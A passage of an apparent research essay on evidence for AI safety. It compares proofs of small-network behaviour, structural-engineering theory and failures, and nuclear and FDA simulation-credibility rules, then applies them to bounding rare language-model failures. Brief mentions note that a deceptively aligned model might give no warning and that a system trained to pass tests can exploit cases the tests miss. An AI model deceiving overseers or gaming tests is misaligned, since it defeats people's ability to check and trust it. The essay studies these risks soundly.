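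To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. A model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest dominates the output. This structure let them prove that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so the proof needs to check only the simple ones. Even shorter proofs also simplify the model's internal matrices. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst value the missing part could take.

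| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is the same in every row. Shorter proofs establish less because they rely on more pessimistic worst-case assumptions. In one of the shortest proofs, a looser bound on the error from one simplification cut the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies and found that, among proofs of the same length, those based on explanations closer to what the model does gave tighter bounds.

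Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle. If a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 1 and with an unknown sign, the total could be as large as 100, but it is typically about 10 if the signs are unrelated. With a million errors, the worst case is a thousand times the typical one. A proof has to use the worst case unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones based on the typical case, giving up formal proof to get a useful estimate.

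*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to replace handwritten proofs of a network's performance with a general recipe. The recipe starts from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes the network's activity at many layers in terms of one shared set of features. At each layer, the error limit is the previous limit multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify an error, plus any new error from that layer. If every layer can triple an error, six layers can multiply it by 729. On small language models that write children's stories, the recipe gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but none for a full model.

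### Specifying what people care about

A proof tool, however powerful, needs a statement to prove. Critics of the proof programme argue that nobody knows how to express "the model will not harm or deceive people" as a formal condition on its outputs, and that finding the right theorem may be harder than proving it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are not easy to formalise in general, but they point to existing theoretical proposals, definitions of harm for particular settings, and the use of several specifications at once. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with easier properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

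IronFleet's omission shows that specialists can leave a gap even when they specify a well-understood kind of software. Antithesis, which sells software testing, writes in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the formal specification of Raft, a protocol Verdi also uses, has prevented a great many bugs, but that such specifications are rarely complete. The gaps would presumably be larger in a specification of how a general-purpose AI system should behave.

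A theorem can be evidence that a system is safe even if its assumptions are uncertain. Suppose we can prove that a system is safe if X is true. A 90% chance that X is true then cuts a 3% risk to about 0.3%. A non-rigorous derivation with a 10% chance of being unsound gives the same figure. The theorem is useful if X is easier to judge than safety itself, but it adds nothing if X merely restates that the system will behave well.

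The reply is harder to apply when the assumptions are certainly false. Many theorems about training assume that the weights change continuously, but real training moves them in steps. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves, continuous training always shrinks w to zero. With steps of size η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the magnitude of w grows without limit once ηλ exceeds 2. If η is 0.1, the theorem's conclusion holds for real training only when λ is below 20.

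The theorem is therefore good evidence if we can show that the real λ is well below 20. If we show this by measurement or by a further approximation, the theorem becomes one step in a non-rigorous derivation. Theorems about infinitely wide networks raise the same difficulty when applied to any real network, because its width is finite.

### Proofs that machines write

Writing proofs has traditionally been slow work for specialists, but AI systems are making it easier. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes the usual method as guess-and-check, in which a language model proposes an invariant and a formal tool checks it. An invariant is a statement that stays true throughout a program's run and from which the desired property follows. The language model can be wrong most of the time without making the result less reliable, because the tool rejects bad guesses. Dalrymple argues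 that the checker is also a good source of feedback for training AI systems. A system trained to write code that passes tests can exploit the cases the tests leave out, but a proof has to cover every case.

If proofs took less effort to write, developers could also verify more of a system. Of the eleven bugs in connecting code, Fonseca and colleagues attribute five to communication, and they conclude that strong formal guarantees for that part would have prevented them. But Ammann notes that as machines write more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to inspect.

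A machine that searches for any program that passes the checker may find one that meets the specification but defeats its purpose. Fonseca and colleagues built a simple tool that made random changes to IronFleet's code. Depending on the function, it needed on average between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to produce a version that no longer discarded duplicate requests but still passed verification. They intended this as a test of specifications, since a developer who sees such a version pass knows that the specification is missing something. This kind of test gets easier as verification does, but it can reveal a gap only if the original program does more than the specification requires.

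For trained neural networks, the main obstacle may be that short proofs don't exist, rather than that proofs take a lot of work to write. If Gross and colleagues are right that many networks have no short explanation of why their small errors don't build up, then no machine could find a short proof that depends on such an explanation. Running the network on every possible input would still be a valid proof, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

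## How structural engineering relies on approximate theory

Structural engineers rarely have proofs that their structures will stand. Jacques Heyman, a Cambridge engineer known for his theory of masonry, said in 2011 that "it is impossible to obtain an exact solution to any problem in engineering" (quoted in *Plastic Limit Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics). People still cross bridges without worrying, and their confidence is mostly justified, partly by approximate theory and partly by things the theory cannot supply.

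### What a beam calculation leaves out

Suppose a solid steel bar, 50 mm wide, 200 mm deep and 6 m long, rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at its middle. The load bends the bar, so the steel near the bottom stretches and the steel near the top shortens. Beam theory assumes that flat cross-sections stay flat and that stress is proportional to stretch. Stress then increases linearly from zero at mid-depth to a maximum at the top and bottom faces.

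The bending moment, which measures the turning effect of the load P, is M = PL/4 at the middle of a span L. The maximum stress in a bar of width b and depth h is 6M/(bh²). If the steel yields (starts to stretch permanently) at 250 newtons per square millimetre, the top and bottom faces reach that stress at a moment of 83 kilonewton-metres (kNm). The load is then 56 kilonewtons (kN), the weight of nearly six tonnes.

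This calculation leaves out the slight warping of real cross-sections, the dent the load makes in the steel directly beneath it, and the stresses locked inside the bar during manufacturing. These effects hardly change the answer for a long, thin beam, but the theory fails for a block as deep as it is long. Engineers know roughly at what proportions it stops working because they have tested beams of many shapes.

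The bar does not collapse at 56 kN. Moin's *Inelastic and Plastic Analysis* describes how yielding starts at the faces and spreads inward as the moment rises. To find the final strength by hand, the University of British Columbia's *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (2024) assumes the steel is at full yield stress everywhere. For this bar, that assumption gives a moment of 250 × bh²/4, or 125 kNm, and a load of 83 kN. No real bar has exactly this stress pattern, since the steel at mid-depth barely stretches.

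### Wrong guesses that are safe

Now suppose thick walls hold both ends of the bar and the load is spread evenly at w kilonewtons per metre. The walls resist rotation, so the bar bends at its ends as well as in the middle. Balancing the forces shows that the end moment and the middle moment must add up to wL²/8, but not how the total is split between them. The split depends on how stiff the walls are, which nobody knows exactly.

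The lower-bound theorem of plasticity lets engineers proceed without knowing. If any pattern of internal forces balances the loads and nowhere exceeds what the material can carry, the structure will carry those loads, even if the real pattern is different. Here are three guesses about the bar, which can carry a moment of 125 kNm at any point:

| Guess about the walls | End moment | Middle moment | Calculated safe load |
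|---|---|---|---|
| They do not resist rotation | 0 | wL²/8 | 27.8 kN per metre |
| They are perfectly rigid | wL²/12 | wL²/24 | 41.7 kN per metre |
| The two moments are equal | wL²/16 | wL²/16 | 55.6 kN per metre |

The true collapse load is 55.6, so none of the guesses is too high. By a companion theorem, the load calculated for any way the structure could collapse is at or above the true one. The calculation for a collapse with full yielding at both ends and the middle also gives 55.6, which confirms the figure.

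The theorem works because steel is ductile, meaning it can keep stretching without losing strength. If the walls are rigid, the ends yield when the load reaches 41.7. They continue to carry 125 kNm while the middle takes the extra load, until the middle also yields at 55.6. A brittle bar with the same strength would snap at its ends at 41.7, so an engineer who assumed equal moments would overestimate its strength by a third.

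The theorem also assumes that the structure does not buckle. A square steel rod 20 mm thick and 2 m long could carry about 100 kN of compression before yielding, and uniform stress in the rod balances that load. But if the rod's ends are free to turn, it bows sideways and gives way at about 7 kN.

BME gives similar counterexamples for masonry. Heyman assumed that stone blocks are infinitely strong, that joints cannot resist being pulled apart, and that blocks never slide. An upside-down pyramid can satisfy the theorem's conditions because its forces balance, although the slightest push topples it. Other counterexamples collapse by sliding. BME's corrected theorem adds a condition to exclude the pyramid, but it still does not rule out collapse by sliding.

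When its conditions are met, the theorem gives engineers a conservative estimate of a structure's strength, but it doesn't limit how far below the true value the estimate can be. The lowest estimate in the table is half the true load. Rondeaux describes how designers use the theorem to choose among possible force patterns in networks of bars without overestimating their strength.

The theorem is conservative only about collapse. The University of British Columbia's notes recommend plastic analysis only where the amount of damage doesn't matter. If the beam were reinforced concrete, a designer who assumed no moment at the ends might put no steel there, and the concrete would crack even though the beam didn't collapse.

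### Safety factors and the reliability index

Strengths and loads also vary, so engineers need a margin. The older method, allowable stress design, keeps the calculated stress below a fixed fraction of the yield stress. The California transport department's *Bridge Design Specifications* (Caltrans, 2024) criticises this method for not recognising that some loads vary more than others. American bridge engineers have had a replacement, load and resistance factor design, since 1994. It multiplies each load by a factor, usually above 1, and the calculated strength by a factor, usually below 1. The factored strength must at least equal the sum of the factored loads.

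To choose the factors, engineers use the reliability index. Suppose beams of a certain design have a mean strength of 350 kN, with a standard deviation of 30. The greatest load in a beam's lifetime has a mean of 200 kN and a standard deviation of 40. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the margin between them has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The reliability index is

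β = (350 − 200) / 50 = 3

The beam fails if the margin falls below zero. Zero is three standard deviations below the mean margin, so the probability of failure is about 0.13%. *Example Factor Calibration Calculations for Platoon Permit Loads*, an article in the concrete bridge magazine *Aspire*, applies the same formula to a bridge that carries convoys of trucks. With a mean resistance of 1,715 and mean loads of 259, 56 and 664, the reliability index is 3.81, meaning that the mean margin is 3.81 standard deviations above zero.

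*Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* explains how the American code's factors were chosen. The code's developers first set the load factors so that each increased load was about two standard deviations above its mean. They then chose strength factors that brought the index close to a target. In the example above, two standard deviations above the mean load is 280 kN, which gives a load factor of 1.4. A strength factor of 0.8 reduces the beam's strength from 350 kN to 280 kN, so the beam, which has an index of 3, just passes.

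The American target reliability index for a single bridge girder is 3.5, a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, according to Aspire (2008). Our beam would need a mean strength of 375 kN to reach it. Whole bridges are usually more reliable than single girders, because when one girder begins to yield, its neighbours take on some of its load.

Suppose the theory overstates the beam's strength by a tenth, an error the calculation would not reveal. The true mean is then about 315 kN rather than 350, the index falls to 115/50 = 2.3, and the failure probability rises to about 1.1%, eight times the figure the engineer calculated.

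Tests can reveal the error in an approximate theory. *Calibration of Resistance Factors for Drilled Shafts for the New FHWA Design Method* compares predictions with tests of 30 concrete foundation shafts. A 1999 design method underestimated their strength by an average of 21%, and its 2010 replacement overestimated it by an average of 2%. The newer method is more accurate, but its average error is slightly on the unsafe side. Engineers can allow for an error once they have measured it. For the beam, lowering the strength factor from 0.8 to 0.72 would restore the reliability index to 3.

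Even with this correction, the calculated probabilities are too low. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) cites a 2003 review that found that the theoretical probability of failure is about a tenth of the actual rate. Accepted foundation designs have theoretical failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the real rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The index accounts for variation in the quantities in the formula, but not for human error or effects the formula leaves out. A tenfold error is tolerable at these levels. A claim that an AI model fails once in a billion times would require far more from a theory that has been tested far less.

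### Three failures

On 29 August 1907 the unfinished Quebec Bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence River, killing 75 workers. The Canadian Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the lower chords near the main pier, huge steel members in compression. Chord A9L buckled first. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* attributes the failure mainly to the latticing, the light bars that tied the parts of each chord together.

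The Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge collapse found that the designers had allowed higher stresses than past practice had established, without the experiments needed to confirm their judgement. They had also underestimated the bridge's own weight and never revised the figure, an error large enough that the bridge would have had to be condemned even if the chords had been strong enough. In the week before the collapse, according to Legion Magazine, the bend in one chord grew from three quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, telegraphed on the day of the collapse that no more load should be added.

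The Royal Commission concluded that engineers did not know enough about steel columns to design a bridge like the Quebec Bridge economically. But it found that they could build a safe one by using considerably more metal, since a large enough margin could make up for the missing knowledge. A second collapse still followed in 1916, killing 13 people (Brady, *The Quebec Bridge collapse*).

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push and calculated that the bridge could withstand about 120 miles per hour. Since the push grows with the square of the wind speed, the wind that destroyed the bridge pushed about an eighth as hard as the design allowed.

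The deck failed by twisting, a motion that the designers had not modelled. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, and the changed airflow added energy to the twisting. A simple equation for the angle of twist θ is

θ″ + 2ω(ζ − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω sets the rate of twisting, ζ measures how quickly the structure absorbs energy, and a measures how quickly the wind supplies it. When a exceeds ζ, each twist is larger than the last. If the difference is 0.01, the twisting grows about 6% per cycle and becomes ten times larger in 37 cycles. That takes about three minutes at five seconds a cycle, which was roughly the rate at Tacoma. The steady-push calculation has no term for the speed of twisting, θ′, so a larger safety factor on the push would not have directly addressed the problem. Wind-tunnel tests later became routine for long bridges.

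The third failure involved a computer model. Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a fjord when a wall cracked and the base sank. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water. It should have withstood 70 metres safely, and a safety factor of 1.5 would have required it to hold until 105.

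Two errors combined, both making the wall seem safer than it was. The designers used the finite-element method, which divides a structure into small blocks and assumes a simple pattern of movement within each one. Their model underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall by 47%, so the true force was nearly twice the calculated one. The code's formula for the wall's strength also overestimated how much compression helps concrete resist shear, and so predicted failure at 120 metres. Each error alone was too large for a safety factor of 1.5 to cover.

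The lower-bound theorem does not apply here because it requires internal forces that balance the loads exactly. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, warns in an exercise about the Sleipner wall that finite-element stresses generally balance the loads only approximately. Engineers reduce the discrepancy by dividing the structure into smaller blocks. Sleipner's engineers could also have checked the shear by hand, since each end of a symmetrical, evenly loaded wall carries half the total load.

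Collins and colleagues say that formal and expensive quality checks missed the errors. A better computer model, built on years of experiments with concrete, predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run. The builder commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Engineers designed the replacement by hand, and most of it was built before new computer results arrived.

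### What engineers have that AI developers lack

All three structures had thin margins where the theory had been tested little. Quebec's stresses exceeded past practice, Tacoma's deck was unusually slender, and Sleipner's walls had to be thin enough for the base to float. Engineers who have good reason to trust an approximate theory usually know the direction of its errors, or have tested it on similar structures and added a margin for the remaining error.

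A new AI system has little of this support. Verification tools give safe-side bounds, but these are too loose to help with large models, and heuristic estimates can err in either direction. Researchers have tested theories of neural networks mostly on small networks and on behaviour common enough to measure. Frontier models are larger, and some of their failures are too rare to measure. Regulators who accept simulation in other fields usually want it compared with measurements.

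Safety margins are harder to transfer to AI. An engineer who distrusts a formula can use more steel, but nobody knows what to add to a network's weights to make it a known amount safer. A developer could require the estimated failure rate to be a thousand times lower than necessary, which would help if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, but not if it were wrong by 38 orders of magnitude, as in the earlier example with 20 features. Restricting what a model can do is closer to adding steel, because it limits the damage even if the theory is wrong.

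AI developers, like structural engineers, can learn from repeated use, since wide use of a model soon reveals its common failures and successive models resemble each other in many ways. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, and it may fail in ways that earlier ones could not. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that modern AI engineering mostly consists of building and training enormous networks, not understanding them. If so, a model's good record gives less reason to trust its successor than a bridge's good record gives to trust another bridge of the same design.

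Developers can also learn from failures, and some publish accounts of them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, is optimistic about this and says, in a conversation summarised in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, that people will see problems with AI systems in advance. This is plausible for gradual or frequent failures. The Quebec chord bent visibly for days, although that warning did not save the workers. A deceptively aligned model might give no such warning. An optimization process might also find the weak points in a theory, whereas wind and water do not search for the weak points in a structure.

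### Whether anyone could prove a bridge safe

Shah has also used bridges to argue against relying on proofs of AI safety. He imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some value K and proves that, under this assumption, the bridge cannot collapse. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, in which a small force repeated at the right rhythm builds up a large motion. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, replied that the proof would cover resonance if it covered every force below K. Resonance follows from the equations of motion, so the designer does not have to think of it in advance. In her view, a good theory needs only reasonable assumptions and does not have to list every way to fail.

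A steady force F moves a simple spring of stiffness k by F/k. A force of the same size that oscillates at the spring's natural frequency moves it by F/(2ζk), where ζ is the damping ratio. With 1% damping, that is 50 times as far. Kosoy is right that a proof covering every frequency would account for this, but the bridge would then have to be 50 times stronger than steady forces require, and nobody would build it. The designer would therefore have to assume something about which frequencies occur, and Shah argued that people go wrong in making such assumptions. Kosoy accepted that these assumptions need independent checking.

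The Tacoma case supports Shah a little more. The wind was fairly steady, and the dangerous force came from the deck's own movement. A designer could not have set K from the wind speed alone, because the force depended on how far the deck had already twisted. Equations that included the airflow would have shown the danger, but somebody first had to realise that the airflow mattered.

Shah doubted that anyone could prove a useful safety guarantee about a complicated environment without unrealistic assumptions, though he did not object to theory in general. He thought that in practice confidence in safety often comes from tests. Kosoy replied that it comes from theory and tests together, and that theory matters more when the stakes are high and the project is unlike earlier ones. Engineers cannot rely on trial and error for a spacecraft bound for Mars, and they need theory to know what their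 tests on Earth show about the flight. Kosoy also suggested calculating how violating an assumption would change the result, to find how large a violation is tolerable, and then checking that the real violation is smaller.

Bridge engineers do something similar when they measure a formula's bias and adjust the strength factor. They can do this because they know what counts as collapse and can load a test beam until it breaks. Shah said he would change his mind considerably if he saw a mathematical definition of AI safety that captured what people mean by it without moving the difficulty elsewhere. Kosoy thought that working towards realistic mathematical models would probably produce valuable insights even if the effort fell short.

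## How regulators accept simulation results as evidence

Nobody can rupture the main cooling pipe of a working nuclear power station to see what happens, so since 1974 American regulators have relied on computer simulations of that accident when they license reactors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts simulations as evidence that metal implants will not fracture or overheat inside patients. These simulations are non-rigorous derivations, and both regulators have written down what a company must show before they will rely on one.

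### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

In a large-break loss-of-coolant accident, a big pipe in the reactor's cooling system ruptures and the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so emergency pumps must refill the reactor before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, gets too hot. American rules limit the cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) simulated the accident with a program called TRAC to try out a method for showing that a plant would stay below this limit.

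Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly and how large its numerical error is. It doesn't require real-world observations. Boyack and colleagues found that the TRAC program's version of one heat-transfer formula contained an error that made the reactor look safer than it was. They added 160°F to the calculated temperature late in the accident to account for the error.

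Validation means checking whether the equations describe the real system, so it needs measurements. When a reactor's coolant pipe breaks, emergency water can flow out through the break before it reaches the bottom of the reactor. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared the simulation code TRAC with experiments on this effect at 1/15, 2/15, 1/5 and full scale. TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom in the small experiments and too little at full scale. An engineer with only the small-scale results would have expected TRAC to make a real reactor look too safe, but at full scale its error made the reactor look less safe than it was.

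Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the true answer could be from the predicted one. Engineers know quantities such as the fuel's conductivity only within a range. Boyack and colleagues varied seven such quantities and found that the cladding's first temperature peak averaged 1,162°F and stayed at or below 1,447°F in 95% of cases. These figures do not yet include the corrections for TRAC's known faults.

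A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations. Even if it passes both, its results are of little use when their uncertainty range includes both safe and unsafe outcomes.

### From prescribed pessimism to best estimates

When the emergency-cooling rule took effect in January 1974, engineers had too little data to say how accurate their programs were. The rule therefore came with Appendix K, a list of features required in every safety calculation. According to the *Item C-4* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the appendix's pessimistic assumptions were meant to make up for the uncertainty in the data. For example, companies had to assume that the fuel would give off 1.2 times the heat in the industry's standard estimate.

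This approach avoids the need to estimate the total error, but it hides how large the safety margin is and where it lies. A 1977 study from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory removed five of the assumptions one at a time, recalculating each time. Boyack and colleagues report that the temperature peak while the reactor was refilling fell by about 700°F in total. The earlier peak, while the water was escaping, hardly changed, so the five assumptions gave a large margin only during refilling.

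In the late 1970s and early 1980s, large experimental programmes supplied the data for "best-estimate" computer programs, which aim to be accurate rather than pessimistic. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* describes how these programs showed that the Appendix K models were conservative, and that the extra margin cost money and restricted operation. A plant with a larger proven margin could, for example, run at higher power or go longer between refuellings.

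In August 1988 the NRC approved a revised rule that kept the 2,200°F limit. Companies could still use the deliberately pessimistic methods of Appendix K, or they could submit a best estimate if they quantified its uncertainty and included that uncertainty when comparing the result with the limit. The NRC thus gave up some pessimism in return for an explicit account of the possible error. This is safe only if the account is complete, because a best estimate has no large hidden margin to cover an error that everybody has missed.

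### The CSAU method

The NRC and its contractors developed a 14-step method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) to show that companies could meet the new requirement. Steps 1 to 6 establish what the program has to get right. Analysts choose one accident and one plant, and experts rank the physical processes by how much they affect the result. The analysts then "freeze" the program, so that later changes cannot invalidate the checks, and compare its documented capabilities with the ranked list.

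In steps 7 to 10, the analysts compare the program with experiments. Some experiments isolate a single process, and others reproduce the whole accident in a smaller facility. The analysts must divide the simulated experiments into computational cells the same way as the plant, because a different division could give a different error. They also measure how the error changes with scale. In steps 11 to 14, they add the uncertainty about the reactor's condition when the accident starts, find how each source of error affects the temperature, and combine these effects.

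For the trial, Boyack and colleagues built up 184 calculated temperatures from TRAC, fitted a simple formula to them, and sampled the formula 50,000 times. They then added corrections for five effects that the simulation handled badly or left out. For the last temperature peak, the calculation went as follows:

| Contribution | Temperature (°F) |
|---|---|
| Peak that 95% of cases stay below | 1,336 |
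| Error in the heat-transfer formula | +160 |
| Steam obstructing the refill | +106 |
| Nitrogen dissolved in the water | +18 |
| Hottest channel in the reactor | −14 |
| Emergency water lost through the break | −34 |
| Total | 1,572 |

The total is 628°F below the limit. TRAC did not model dissolved nitrogen, but the team could put a bound on its effect because someone had thought of it. However, the list of processes comes from expert judgement, and a process the experts leave out, as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have left out twisting, gets no correction.

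Nobody has tested the whole accident in a full-scale plant. Boyack and colleagues treat comparisons with smaller facilities as supporting evidence only, because the results do not transfer directly to a reactor. Their confidence in the simulation at full scale comes from experiments on separate processes, a few of them at full scale, and from the ranges they measured for each source of error.

### Why 59 runs give a 95/95 bound

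Analysts can bound the temperature more simply, without the fitted formula. They run the program 59 times, each time choosing every uncertain input at random from its range. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would give a temperature at or below the highest of the 59. Engineers call this a 95/95 bound.

To see why, let T be the temperature that exactly 95% of possible runs stay below. Each random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T. The highest result is too low to serve as a bound only if all 59 runs fall below T, and the chance of that is

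0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The chance that at least one run reaches T is therefore 1 − 0.0485, or about 95.1%. With 58 runs it would be 94.9%, just short of the target. The argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain, so a program with a hundred uncertain inputs still needs only 59. The statistics behind such bounds go back to at least the 1940s.

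The analyst must fix the number of runs in advance. If a company does three separate sets of 59 runs and reports the set with the lowest maximum, that maximum is a valid bound only if all three maximums are. The chance of this is 0.951³, or about 86%.

A bigger limitation is that the 59 runs sample the program's predictions, not the reactor's behavior. If TRAC's heat-transfer formula makes every predicted temperature 160°F too low, the highest prediction is also 160°F too low. More runs would not fix this, so CSAU adds separate corrections for known faults.

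The number of runs needed grows quickly for rarer events, as in failure-free testing. Bounding the temperature that 99.9% of runs stay below takes about 3,000 runs. The 95/95 bound takes far fewer runs because it allows up to 5% of cases to exceed it.

### The FDA's guidance for medical devices

Nuclear regulators developed their approach for a few programs and a few accidents, but the FDA needed one that would suit any physics-based model of any device. In November 2023 it issued *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard. Both define credibility as trust, based on all the available evidence, in a model's ability to predict. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the guidance in a 2024 FDA webinar of the same title.

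The guidance has nine steps. A company first states its question of interest, which should be narrow and about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is specific enough. The company then states the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be used alongside it, such as laboratory tests on real implants.

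The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms somebody. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. If a simulation is the only evidence that an implant will not break, its influence is high. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, regardless of how good the model is. If a wrong answer would only inconvenience the patient, the consequence is low. A chart combines influence and consequence into one rating of model risk.

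In the next three steps, the company plans its evidence in proportion to the rating. Pathmanathan's slides for the webinar (2024) list eight kinds of evidence, including software checks, laboratory tests, and comparisons with animal or clinical data. For each kind, the company defines levels of rigour and chooses one. To validate a model against laboratory tests, for example, it might test one sample, several samples, or enough samples for a statistical conclusion. The company could justify the middle level for a medium-risk model. It also explains in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends discussing the plan with its staff at this point. Finally, the company gathers the evidence, judges whether it supports the intended use, and writes a report.

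Agreeing on the plan early makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results, but a company that misses one of its goals may still argue that the evidence is adequate. None of the steps produces a number for credibility. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, said at the webinar that the choice of how much evidence to gather "comes down to a justification exercise". Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, said a company could in theory get approval for a device in the highest-risk class with simulations alone, but that this would be quite challenging in practice because the model's influence would be at its maximum.

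V&V 40 assumes that a company can validate its model with controlled laboratory tests. Such tests often work even when nobody can observe the harm itself. For example, doctors cannot easily measure how much a metal implant heats up inside a patient during an MRI scan, so engineers compare the model with a laboratory experiment. The FDA wrote its own guidance partly because laboratory tests are not practical for every use of a model.

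The guidance covers physics-based and other first-principles models but excludes standalone machine-learning and statistical models. Pathmanathan acknowledged that there is no clear line between the two kinds. For a device that combines them, he recommended separating the parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and using the agency's other resources for the machine learning. He hoped that more specific guidance would follow. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs, which also starts from a question of interest, a context of use and an assessment of model risk. Both documents concern models that predict something about a patient or a product, rather than claims about how often a language model itself will fail, but the steps are general enough to try on such claims.

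### The NRC's proposal of 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a similar approach for reactors, as part of a large package of changes called *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. At present, a plant operator that changes a method of safety analysis usually needs the NRC's approval, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a company's programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for a particular method. The company could then change the method without a new review, as long as the new version met the programme's criteria. The NRC cites the FDA's guidance as the most prominent step in this direction.

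The proposal's summary of major provisions lists no change to the 2,200°F limit or Appendix K, although a separate measure would let applicants propose alternatives to prescriptive requirements in general. The proposal had not become final by October 2026. That month, the NRC described a different rule as its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

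The NRC argues that the new route would particularly help advanced reactors, whose designers could improve their methods as operating data came in. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the package overall but doubts this point in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee describes the route as one for low- or medium-risk models, and thinks it would attract established vendors because they have operating experience and test data. Advanced reactors have little of either, so their designers may find the route difficult to use.

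AI developers are more like the designers of advanced reactors. They change their models often, so a regulator might well prefer to approve a process for judging derivations rather than each new derivation. But people come to trust such a process by comparing its past judgements with what happened, and no record of that kind exists for rare failures of language models.

### The FDA's steps applied to a language model

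Suppose a developer wants to use a mechanistic estimate to support the earlier claim that the engineering assistant suggests a catastrophic action on fewer than one in a billion requests. The FDA's steps would look roughly like this:

| Step | For the assistant | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question of interest | Is the failure rate on customers' requests below one in a billion? | Yes |
| 2. Context of use | An estimate from the weights, alongside ordinary tests | Yes, for a stated input distribution |
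| 3. Model risk | High influence and severe consequences | Yes, and the rating is the highest |
| 4. Credibility evidence | Software checks and comparisons with sampling | Only for failures common enough to sample |
| 5. Goals for the evidence | How many networks to test, how large, and how rare the failures | Yes |
| 6. Case for the plan | Why accuracy on common failures would carry over to rare ones | No |
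| 7. Gathering the evidence | Running the comparisons | Only for failures common enough to sample |
| 8. Judging the evidence | Whether it supports a rate of one in a billion | No |
| 9. Report | Methods, results and limitations | Yes |

The risk rating is high because ordinary tests cannot reach the claimed rate. Three million failure-free trials would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and the derivation alone would have to justify the remaining factor of a thousand. Much less depends on reactor simulations. Draft guidance that accompanies the NRC's proposal would require conservative analysis of accidents whose initial cause occurs at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If an accident occurs once in 10,000 years and the temperature exceeds the calculated value in 5% of cases, that happens about once in 200,000 years. The simulation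 accounts for a factor of 20 in that figure, and the rarity of the accident accounts for the rest. The temperature limit may also be hundreds of degrees above the calculated value.

Verification is in one respect easier for the assistant than for a reactor, because a network's weights specify exactly what it computes, while a reactor program's equations only approximate real steam and metal. The estimate's error is therefore a kind of numerical error. Engineers measure numerical error by repeating a calculation with smaller steps until the answer stops changing. A developer could likewise have the estimator track more and more relationships between the network's activations until the estimate stops changing. But that estimate can still be wrong, like the layer-by-layer estimate for the network with the scrambled function.

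Validation is the main gap. The developer can check the estimate against failures that are common enough to count, but the claim concerns failures that nobody may ever see. The small network from earlier, with output y = max(h₁ − h₂, 0), shows how misleading the first kind of check can be. The bell-curve shortcut gives these estimates of how often y exceeds various values:

| Event | True frequency | Shortcut's estimate | Error |
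|---|---|---|---|
| y > 1 | 1 in 9.3 | 1 in 8.9 | about 4% too high |
| y > 2 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 130 | 1.9 times too low |
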